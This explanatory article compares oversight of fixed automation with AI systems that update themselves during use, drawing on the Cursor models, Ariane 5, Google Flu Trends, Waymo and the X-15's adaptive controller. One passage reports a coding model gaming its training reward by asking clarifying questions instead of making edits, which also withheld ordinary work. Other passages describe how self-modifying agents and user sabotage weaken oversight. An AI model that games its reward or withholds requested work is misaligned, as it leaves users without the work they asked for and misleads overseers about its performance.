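# Overseeing AI systems that revise their own rules, compared with fixed automation

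## What separates fixed automation from a system that changes its own rules?

Automation means having a machine carry out a task without a person deciding each step. Examples include thermostats, bank fraud filters, aircraft autopilots and language models that answer customers' letters. Most automation is fixed. People decide in advance how the machine will respond, then test, approve and deploy it, and it keeps responding that way until they replace it. An adaptive system changes how it responds while it works, based on the data it has processed so far.

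Fixed automation tends to fail when conditions leave the range its designers planned for, and they often do. At the engineering company Bosch, models that predict when factory machines need maintenance had to handle 25 product configurations in five years. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, found on Bosch's data that methods built to learn new configurations without losing the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, which ranged from simply retraining on new data to using a separate model for each configuration. But once a system has changed itself, the version that is running may no longer be the one that the people responsible for it tested and approved. We need to define some terms before asking whether people can oversee such a system as reliably as they oversee fixed automation.

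### The two formulas

Fixed automation fits on one line:

a = π(s)

An automated system receives a situation s (a transfer of 4,000 euros, a sensor reading, a typed question) and takes an action a. Engineers call the mapping from situations to actions the policy, written π. The automation counts as fixed if π stays constant between releases made by people, whether a programmer wrote π as rules or a training run produced it from millions of examples. A fixed system's output can still vary. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so one question can get two different answers, but the odds of each answer stay the same.

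An adaptive system needs a second line:

a = π_θ(s)

θ′ = f(θ, experience, feedback)

θ (theta) stands for whatever is adjustable in the system and lasts from one task to the next. It might be a single number in a simple filter, while in a neural network it is the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. The subscript in π_θ means that the mapping depends on θ. Experience is the record of situations the system met and what it did in them, and feedback is any signal of how well that went. The update rule, f, turns all this into a new setting, θ′, from which the cycle starts again.

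If θ₀ is the approved version and f is the update rule, the system runs on θ₁ = f(θ₀, …) after one update and on θ₂ = f(θ₁, …) after two. After a hundred updates, its behaviour depends on θ₀, f, and a hundred batches of experience that didn't exist during testing.

If θ is counted as part of the situation, an adaptive system can be described as one large fixed mapping from the pair (s, θ) to an action and a new θ. Even f may stay fixed while θ changes. The distinction still matters for testing, because the testers tried the system only at θ₀. To draw equally strong conclusions about the adaptive version, they would have to test it at every θ it might reach.

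### Five steps from fixed to self-changing

Real systems differ in how much of themselves they can change without a person stepping in. Five steps cover the range.

1. Hand-written rules. People wrote π out line by line, as in a bank rule that flags every transfer above 5,000 euros.
2. A locked learned model. Training produced π, and people then froze its parameters. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a small part of this kind in 2022, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain recount in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: a formula with 11 inputs, among them the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, scored each new suggestion, and Copilot hid those scoring under 15 percent.
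3. A model that people retrain and re-approve. The coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, partly on trillions of tokens (word fragments) of data on how people and coding agents work. Use did shape the model, but only by way of a new named release.
4. A model that tunes its parameters online, meaning during use, within a structure that people fixed. A fraud threshold that moves by itself belongs here. So does Titans, a Google research design in which a small memory module updates its own weights whenever something surprising comes in, while the large core model beside it stays frozen.
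5. An agent that can alter its memory, tools, code, weights or even its update rule. An agent, in this sense, is a language model fitted out with software that lets it carry out tasks of many steps.

The steps measure how much a system can change without new approval, not how capable or dangerous it is. A locked language model can do far more, both good and bad, than a system that only adjusts its own threshold.

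The last step covers many kinds of change. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a paper on self-improving agents, lists what such an agent can change. Training alters its weights, but its source code (including its standing instructions), long-term memory and library of tools can change without any training. For agents, then, θ has to include all of these.

Liu and van der Schaar also ask who controls the learning process. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager chooses its own goals and writes new skills as small programs, but it repeats the same loop of exploring and learning, which its designers fixed. In the notation above, θ grows while f stays fixed. Liu and van der Schaar found that most existing self-improving agents work this way, and they argue that agents will have to control more of the loop to keep improving across new domains.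 An agent that did so would be rewriting f, and the people overseeing it would lose the one part of the system that had stayed fixed.

### What deployed systems did in late 2026

Most deployed AI systems do not update their weights while they answer, according to the financial-information company S&P Global. When a model seems to learn during use, it is usually responding to more text. People often assume that any machine-learning system keeps learning as they use it, and S&P Global calls this a common perception of generative AI.

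People use the name for three different things. A model that a user has corrected often does better later in the same conversation, because the correction is now part of the text it is working from. In the formula, s has grown but θ is unchanged. The improvement is lost when the conversation ends.

Persistent memory lasts longer because the software around the model saves notes and gives them back to it in a later session. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from January 2026, describes the memory of Anthropic's Claude as a separate database that the model consults much as it would an attached file. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel compares this to a line of saxophone students, each of whom starts without ever having played and gets only the previous student's written notes.

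Continual learning is the third, and the only one that changes the model itself. Lawfare defines it as a model's capacity to update its encoded information after initial training, based on data it encounters during use.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) distinguishes systems with persistent memory from adaptive systems because people can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. Memory is easier to repair, but a saved note that steers what an agent does next month is still part of θ as defined here. An agent that writes its own notes and acts on them later is therefore on the fifth step, even if the model inside it is locked. Even when the model's weights are frozen, the product as a whole may no longer be the one people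 tested.

No leading laboratory was publicly known in late 2026 to update the weights of its frontier models continuously from use. At the start of the year, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and judged continual learning at scale still some way off for frontier models. Transformer reported the same, adding that praise typed into a chat doesn't change the weights. On 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still described current models as lacking basic learning capabilities. This evidence comes mostly from outsiders, and laboratories disclose little about how often they change a deployed model, so an undisclosed exception remains possible.

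The nearest thing to a public exception was Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and in 2025 handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The rewards were based on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, while most other providers released a new model every few months.

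By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs the updated model against its test suites and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours.

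That puts Composer between the third step and the fourth. Its weights change in response to live use within hours, but each version must first pass an update gate, a check required before a change takes effect. The classification depends on whether a person approves each version or the pipeline does so alone, and the post doesn't include that detail. SpaceX, which owns a leading laboratory, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. By 1 December it had renamed the product Grok Build, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop was still running by then.

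Other companies have reasons to hold back from updating deployed models. One is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of continual learning as keeping total error low across a sequence of tasks that arrive one at a time, each with a different kind of data. An update based only on new data can undo what the model learned from earlier data. Another reason is sabotage, since users who could change a model by talking to it could also deliberately make it worse. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates a trust problem as much as a tooling problem, and guesses that they will first take hold in busy, valuable work with clear feedback. Code completion fits that description well because the user either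 accepts the suggestion or doesn't.

### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight here means that the people responsible for a system can reliably predict what it will do, notice when it goes wrong, correct it, and trace the cause. What counts as reliable differs by task, but the standard for each task must be the same for fixed and adaptive systems.

To predict a system's behaviour reliably, people must be able to say beforehand how it will act over a stated range of situations, with a known error rate, and the prediction must stay true for as long as they rely on it. A locked model doesn't change between releases, so a test result still describes the same model until the next one. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. But nobody can work out a large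 network's behaviour by reading its weights, so prediction is imperfect even for a locked model.

Overseers have to notice a problem before the harm grows large, so a system that changes faster needs more frequent reviews. If a team reviews its system once a week and a new version arrives every five hours, about 33 versions go by between reviews. Overseers also need a measure other than the training score, because a system can raise that score by doing the wrong thing. Composer's training rewarded good edits and penalised bad ones, but the model could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues caught this because they were also tracking how often the model made edits, and that rate was falling.

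A correction must remove a fault and keep it from returning. For fixed automation, rollback (restoring an earlier, known version) usually does this. In an adaptive system, rollback may only delay the fault, because the same update rule, applied to similar experience, can produce it again. Cursor's engineers repaired the update rule itself by changing the reward.

Tracing means finding out which version acted and what made it that way. For a locked model, the search ends at an approved release. In a model that learns in use, the cause might be the original training, something it learned later, or both, and finding it requires stored versions and a record of what went into each update. Tracing is harder when several parts of a system learn at once. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that when such a system fails, "you don't really know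 who's making the mistakes."

### A bank rule, worked through

A bank uses a fixed rule that flags every transfer above 5,000 euros. Fraudsters find this out and start sending 4,000 instead. The rule misses all of these transfers, and anyone who reads it can see why. It will keep missing them until a person changes the threshold.

Suppose the bank lets the system adjust its own threshold, θ, which starts at 5,000 euros. Every night, the update rule f sets θ to 500 euros below the smallest fraud that customers reported in the past month. The first frauds at 4,000 euros get through, but after customers report them, f lowers θ to 3,500 and the system starts catching frauds of that size.

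It also stops honest people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary day has 20 frauds at 4,000 euros and 600 honest transfers between 3,500 and 5,000 euros. The bank now stops 30 honest transfers for every fraud it newly catches. Nobody at the bank chose that ratio, and it could as easily have been 3 or 300, because the update rule doesn't take honest customers into account.

Designers can choose the trade-off by writing it into the feedback. Jackson and colleagues describe a simplified version of how they did this for Tab. They wanted a suggestion to appear only if the user had at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it, so they set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when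 p is above 25 percent.

The bank could reason the same way. If it decides that catching one fraud is worth stopping 20 honest customers, it should flag a group of transfers only when more than 1 in 21 (about 4.8 percent) is fraudulent. Between 3,500 and 5,000 euros, 20 in 620 transfers are fraudulent, or 3.2 percent. The new threshold is therefore a mistake by the bank's own judgement, and a better rule would flag transfers in a narrower band around 4,000 euros.

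All four tasks are harder with the self-adjusting rule. Under the fixed rule, a clerk can say in January what will happen to a 4,000-euro transfer in June, but under the self-adjusting rule the clerk would need to know which frauds customers will report by then. A single report of a 600-euro fraud would lower the threshold to 100 euros and stop nearly every transfer, and a malicious customer could arrange that. A manager who watches only fraud losses will see them fall and miss the damage, which shows up in complaints from honest customers. If the manager resets the threshold to 5,000 euros, it will return to 3,500 the next morning because last month's reports still count. When a customer asks why the bank stopped a 3,600-euro transfer, the answer depends on that day's threshold and the report that set it. A log with one number per night is enough to find both here, but few adaptive systems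 are this easy to trace.

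## Why does fixed automation fail when conditions change?

The bank's 5,000-euro rule failed even though it still worked as designed. Whoever wrote it assumed that thieves move large sums, and nothing in the rule checked whether they still did. Engineers call a system brittle when it works well in the conditions its designers planned for but fails sharply outside them.

Fixed automation fails when conditions change because it keeps applying its rules outside the situations its designers had in mind. Their analysis and testing support the claim that the rules produce acceptable actions in those situations, but the machine contains only the rules. The limits on where the rules apply stay in a design document or in somebody's head, so the machine computes an action for any situation it encounters. Designers can add a check that the situation is still one they planned for, but the check takes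 computing time, and they can only write one for an assumption they have noticed making.

### Holland and the expert systems

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers complained that expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, were brittle. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed that these programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used "brittle" to mean that they were hard to extend beyond their planned scope and usually gave no sign when a case lay outside it.

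McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. Used as intended, it did about as well as specialists. If a doctor typed in a bacterium that scientists had identified only after MYCIN was finished, it returned "unrecognized response". If the doctor reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. A doctor who sees "unrecognized response" at least knows to look elsewhere, but gets no sign from MYCIN that the cholera advice is wrong.

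In 1986 John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed a remedy. His essay "Escaping Brittleness" argued that expert systems respond properly only in narrow domains, and that people have to repair them after even slight shifts. A programmer who enters all the knowledge by hand must also foresee the situations the system will face, and Holland expected new ones to keep arising. He called this "perpetual novelty", according to Forrest and Mitchell in *Adaptive Computation*. Twenty years later, in Husbands's *An Interview with John Holland*, he still objected to the notion that "you can just put it all in as expertise."

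Holland's alternative was a set of rules that compete. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, describes the standard version. Each rule has a condition made of the characters 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so the condition 1#1 covers both 111 and 101. Every rule that matches the current situation makes a bid:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Specificity is the share of the condition that isn't #. Strength is the credit the rule has accumulated so far, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. A rule with a higher bid is more likely to act. When a rule acts, it transfers strength equal to its bid to the rules that acted just before it and receives any reward that follows, so credit passes back to the earlier actions that led to success. From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection, creates new rules from strong ones and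 replaces weak rules with them.

With β = 0.1 and the situation 111, the rule 1#1, which has a strength of 90, bids 0.1 × 2/3 × 90 = 6. The more general rule 1##, which has a strength of 120, bids 0.1 × 1/3 × 120 = 4. If conditions change and 1#1 no longer leads to reward, it loses its bid each time it acts. Once its strength drops below 60, the general rule outbids it, and the system's behaviour shifts without a programmer changing it. In the notation of the two formulas, θ is the rules and their strengths, and f is the procedure that updates strengths and breeds new rules.

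Holland's explanation of the problem has held up better than this solution. Bull reports that people found the full system complex and could not easily get the behaviour Holland had envisaged, and that interest waned until Stewart Wilson published a simpler, more successful design in 1995.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single unchecked assumption.

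Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. Engineers had reused the unit from Ariane 4 with practically the same software. One routine aligned the sensors while the rocket stood on the pad and produced nothing meaningful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used this quick restart once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the project kept the routine so that the two rockets would have software in common.

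The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could overflow, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

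Nobody compared the assumption with the new trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification, so the supplier did not test the unit against that data. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion overflowed in the backup unit, which shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent a diagnostic pattern instead of flight data, and the rocket's main computer processed the pattern as a measurement. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

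The backup was there to cover a random breakdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a flight and that the breakdowns are independent. Then both fail on only one flight in a million. But two copies of π that receive the same s produce the same a, and that includes the case where a is "shut down". A better estimate is

P(both fail) ≈ p² + q

where p is the chance that one unit breaks down at random and q is the chance that the flight produces an input that the shared software mishandles. Adding an identical unit turns p into p² and does nothing to q. On Ariane 5's trajectory q was close to 1, so ten units would have shut down as surely as two.

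The specification required each unit to halt its processor after any exception, which makes sense if a chip has failed and a working spare can take over. The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. It recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimate, and that engineers assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it is correct.

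### Learned models that stay frozen

A model trained on examples, instead of given hand-written rules, depends on future cases resembling its training data. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) concludes that the brittleness of 1980s expert systems applies equally to systems trained on large amounts of data. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives examples from computer vision. Snow half covering a lane marking caused problems for driverless cars, and four black and white stickers on a stop sign caused one algorithm to misread it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong. Cummings doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because every new sensor and set of conditions requires more data.

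The vision models in those examples are several generations old, but even a much better model's accuracy can decay once its makers freeze it and it stops learning. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is a well-measured case. It used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could publish figures collected from clinics. Google's engineers revised the model in 2009 and then left it essentially alone until late 2013.

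In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends' weekly estimates with the CDC's figures. From August 2011, the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they reached about double the CDC's number. A simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports was more accurate, with an average error of 0.311 compared with 0.486 for Google's model.

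Lazer and colleagues thought the most likely cause was a change in Google's own search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. The same amount of flu could then produce more searches about flu, while the model kept converting searches into estimates of illness at the old rate. This explanation is an inference, because Google had not published the search terms that the model used. The remedy was easier to test, and when the researchers combined Google's estimates with the CDC's recent reports, the error fell to 0.232. This kind of decay in accuracy is one reason some regulators no longer insist that medical models stay locked.

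### Closed lanes in California

Waymo's driverless taxis react to their surroundings all the time, but the evidence suggests that they don't learn from them on the road. A 2020 paper by Waymo staff on the company's safety methods describes how the company decides whether a new software release is ready for its cars. The recalls of November 2026 are also consistent with people revising the software. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for one fault and was still developing a remedy for the other. There may be smaller changes between releases, such as updates to road maps, but the driving software appears to belong on the third of the five steps, as a learned system that people revise and release again.

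In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. California restricted the service, and the company took corrective steps. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The incursions continued. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in the rest of the country.

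Eight days after the order, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes and found no final fix in the company's filing. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury related to the closed lanes.

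Nobody has published an account of these failures as detailed as the Ariane board's, so it isn't clear which assumption in the software was wrong. A lane closure is the kind of event that exposes a wrong assumption, because the asphalt and painted lines are unchanged but no longer show where cars may drive. The recall also resembles the Ariane 5 failure, in which two units ran the same software. If one car mishandles a closure, thousands of others with the same software are liable to do so too.

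### What an overseer gains when the system stays the same

After the loss of Flight 501, investigators reproduced the chain of events that led to the failure by running the inertial unit's software in a simulation with the flight's actual trajectory. If the software had revised itself during the flight, they would first have had to reconstruct the version that was running when it failed. They still needed good records from the flight. The rocket transmitted failure data only from whichever inertial unit failed first, so to learn what had happened in the active unit, they had to find it among debris scattered over 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna and read its memory.

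Test results for fixed automation also continue to apply to the version in use. Engineers who flew the X-15 rocket planes with fixed control gains (settings for how strongly the controls respond) had this advantage over colleagues working with the one that tuned its own. But a test result describes a system under certain conditions, and those conditions can change even when the system doesn't. Everything that Ariane 4's flights had shown about the alignment software was still true in 1996, but it didn't apply to Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

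Finally, one correction can repair every copy. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off, a change that removes this fault from every later rocket carrying the software. At the bank with the self-adjusting threshold, by contrast, the manager's correction lasted only until the next morning. The correction has to be right, though, and Waymo's steps after May evidently weren't enough. Until people can repair π, they can keep the system away from the situations it mishandles. A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, and because the software doesn't change by itself in the meantime, people don't have to keep revising the restriction to cover a changing fault.

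### Fixed systems that are still hard to oversee

Those advantages help only after someone notices that something is wrong. Each weekly figure from Google Flu Trends looked like an ordinary estimate, and the error was visible only in comparison with the CDC's count. Many automated systems have no second source to compare against. Even when Ariane 5's software detected and reported its own error, the next system processed the report as flight data.

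How an overseer can catch a silent failure depends on what has changed. Sometimes the inputs leave the familiar range, as horizontal bias did. The overseer can catch this with a simple alarm that goes off when a live value exceeds the largest one recorded in testing. In other cases the inputs look normal but no longer mean what they did. If a thousand searches for "fever" used to go with 50 sick people and now go with 25, the overseer can't detect the change from the number of searches alone. They have to find out how many people are sick, which takes time and money and is often the work the model was supposed to save.

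Size is another obstacle. Someone can read the bank's rule in a few seconds, but a system with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion combinations. Testing every combination at a thousand a second takes about 12 days. With 50 conditions, it takes about 36,000 years. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts that expert systems could take years or even decades to build, became brittle at scale and were difficult to evaluate. People could read each rule but could not foresee what thousands of them would do together. The Ariane engineers had only seven variables to consider and had identified the dangerous one. Their reasons for leaving it unprotected did not appear in the source code, and the Board found that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

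Another problem gets worse as automation improves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described it in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers see people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can specify in advance, which is D in the notation above. The operator is left with the cases that the designers could not work out how to automate.

The operator also has to notice when such a case arrives. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a motivated person can't stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without practice. Suppose an operator works 2,000 hours a year. If the machine needs help once every 10 hours, the operator takes control 200 times a year and stays in practice. If engineers improve it so that it needs help once every 10,000 hours, the operator takes control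 once in five years, probably in a situation that no one foresaw. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

In her paper, she argues from other people's studies and industry experience rather than from an experiment, but later accidents fit her argument. Cummings discusses the deaths of several Tesla drivers who were using the company's Autopilot driving aid, and of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car under human supervision. Cummings attributes these deaths to automation that failed to perceive what was ahead and to inattentive drivers who hadn't realised that the car still needed their judgement.

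None of this depends on whether the system changes itself. Operators are easier to train on a fixed system, because it will fail in the same cases next year as it does this year, and they can rehearse those cases in a simulator. But this training only helps if there is an operator in place. Waymo's taxis have no driver on board, and when three of them entered the closure on Route 101, the people closest to the problem were whoever was working on the road.

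## What happened when an aircraft's control system tuned itself?

In the 1960s, NASA and the US Air Force flew fixed and adaptive automation in nearly identical aircraft. The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air, before the pilot glided down to Edwards Air Force Base in California. A typical flight lasted about 12 minutes. Two of the three X-15s had stability systems with fixed gains, which changed only if the pilot selected a new setting. The third, X-15-3, had the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted its gains automatically.

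The comparison is imperfect because X-15-3 also had a different instrument display, an autopilot, and a stick that commanded a rate of rotation as well as moving the tail directly. But the same programme flew both kinds of system for years and had pilots rate them phase by phase. The adaptive aircraft was the one that crashed, and engineers have disagreed ever since about how much its controller was to blame.

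### How the MH-96 set its gain

An aircraft's stability system moves the tail surfaces to counter unwanted rotation, and the gain sets how far they move. At a gain of 0.5, the system moves them 1 degree when the nose rises at 2 degrees per second.

The best gain depends on the air. What matters for stability is roughly a product:

loop gain = controller gain × control effectiveness

Control effectiveness is how strongly the aircraft rotates for each degree of tail movement. It is close to zero at the top of an X-15 flight and rises quickly on the way down. If it rises tenfold while the controller gain stays the same, the loop gain also rises tenfold. Wobbles die out slowly when the loop gain is too low, but when it is too high, the controls start to oscillate because each correction always arrives slightly late and overshoots. Engineers can prepare a table of gains for different flight conditions,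 but only if they know the aerodynamics in advance.

Honeywell's engineers used oscillation to measure how close the system was to instability, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). When the pilot moved the stick, a simple circuit calculated how an ideal aircraft would respond. In pitch, the ideal aircraft would complete about 63 percent of the change in rotation rate within half a second. The MH-96 compared this response with the actual rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain, and used the result to move the tail. Meanwhile, a part called the gain changer kept raising the gain until the control loop reached the edge of instability and a small, fast oscillation appeared. It then lowered the gain enough to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

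Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain changer as

y = |G_f·δ_ad| − k_set

δ_ad is the command that the MH-96 adds to the pilot's own. G_f is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would show up, around half a cycle per second in their reconstruction. The vertical bars turn negative swings into positive ones, so the result measures the size of the oscillation. The threshold k_set is the largest oscillation the designers would accept. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. For example, if k_set is 0.2 degrees (all figures here are invented), a filtered oscillation of 0.5 degrees gives y = 0.3, so the gain falls. An oscillation of 0.1 degrees gives y = −0.1, so the gain rises.

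In the two formulas, θ is the MH-96's three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and f is the procedure that raises and lowers them. The engineers fixed f and set upper and lower limits on θ, which puts the MH-96 on the fourth of the five steps. It is a very simple adaptive system whose whole update rule fits on one line.

The rule could still fail. A negative y was supposed to mean that the gain was safely low, but y was also negative whenever something kept the oscillation from reaching the filter. Slack in the X-15's control linkages could do this. Small commands then didn't move the tail, so no oscillation developed, and the gain drifted above the safe value until a larger disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook. Earlier test flights on an F-101 fighter, which had much less slack, hadn't prepared the engineers for this. They found it on the ground, when they connected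 the electronics to a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls. They largely cured the shaking by making the gain drop faster and by slowing the servos, the small motors that carried the MH-96's commands, but the gain could still climb too high.

### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961 and was on board for all 65 of the X-15-3's flights. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems in most phases of flight. According to NASA, this was because both kinds damped oscillations well enough in thick air that pilots didn't notice a difference.

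Pilots did notice the difference in thin air. During reentry, the MH-96's high gain removed most of the wobble before the air thickened and the deceleration built up. With fixed gains, the wobble usually lasted into that phase, when its frequency changed so quickly that a pilot trying to damp it by hand could easily make it worse. One X-15 pilot judged the adaptive aircraft vastly superior outside the atmosphere and during entry, but he also credited the autopilot and the stick, so not all of the advantage came from the self-adjusting gain.

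The MH-96 handled faults well, which made them harder to notice. It had two parallel channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Over the whole programme, two lasting failures affected performance, and pilots detected only one. Eight more electronic components failed without any effect in flight, and only maintenance technicians found them. NASA counted this as a strength, and it was one for a pilot in the middle of a 12-minute flight, but it also meant he could be flying with less backup than he knew.

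The gain was also hard to predict. The MH-96 was meant to keep the gain near the critical value, where oscillation begins, but most of the time it didn't. Stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise produced signals in the filter's frequency band, and the gain changer lowered the gain in response, as it would for a real oscillation. Pilots could rarely feel the difference. On one flight, though, electrical noise degraded the controls so badly that the pilot switched from automatic to manual control of the small steering rockets.

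The opposite error was more dangerous. On two flights, X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll, which NASA traced to electrical saturation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a circuit can carry at most 10 volts. A steady 5-volt command with a 1-volt ripple passes through intact, but a 12-volt command with the same ripple comes out as a flat 10 volts, without the ripple. The filter then has no oscillation to measure, y falls to −k_set, and the gain rises when it should fall. On these flights the pitch gain went far above its critical value, and the tail began to swing as fast as its actuators allowed. The X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so the pitch motion left no movement available for roll control.

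The pilot regained control both times. By 1967, the people running the programme had seen this failure in flight, and ground simulator tests had already shown the danger of driving the tail at its maximum speed.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Air Force Major Michael Adams was flying X-15-3 that day. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timed sequence of what happened.

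One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. NASA later explained that the motor was a commercial product with a high-voltage component. Engineers had flown it at lower altitudes without trouble and assumed it would also work in thin air.

Adams reported two warning lights, one for the flight-data computer and one for the instruments. He then switched his main attitude indicator to a second mode meant for precise pointing, in which the same needles had different meanings. Nothing on the instrument showed which mode it was in. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft banked further than intended, and its nose began to drift to the right. Near the peak of the flight, at 266,000 feet, the aircraft was pointing about 15 degrees off course.

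At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets that steer the X-15 where there is little air. Barshi and colleagues think he was reading the indicator as though it were still in its normal mode, and he didn't correct the drift. Ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading, but they had other signs of trouble, including erratic data and a colleague's report that Adams was having a control problem. At 10:33:25 the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin. The aircraft had gone out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014).

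After three turns the X-15 came out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. It was at about 118,000 feet, in principle high enough to roll upright and pull out. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second. This prevented the aircraft from pulling out of the dive. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

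### How much was the controller to blame?

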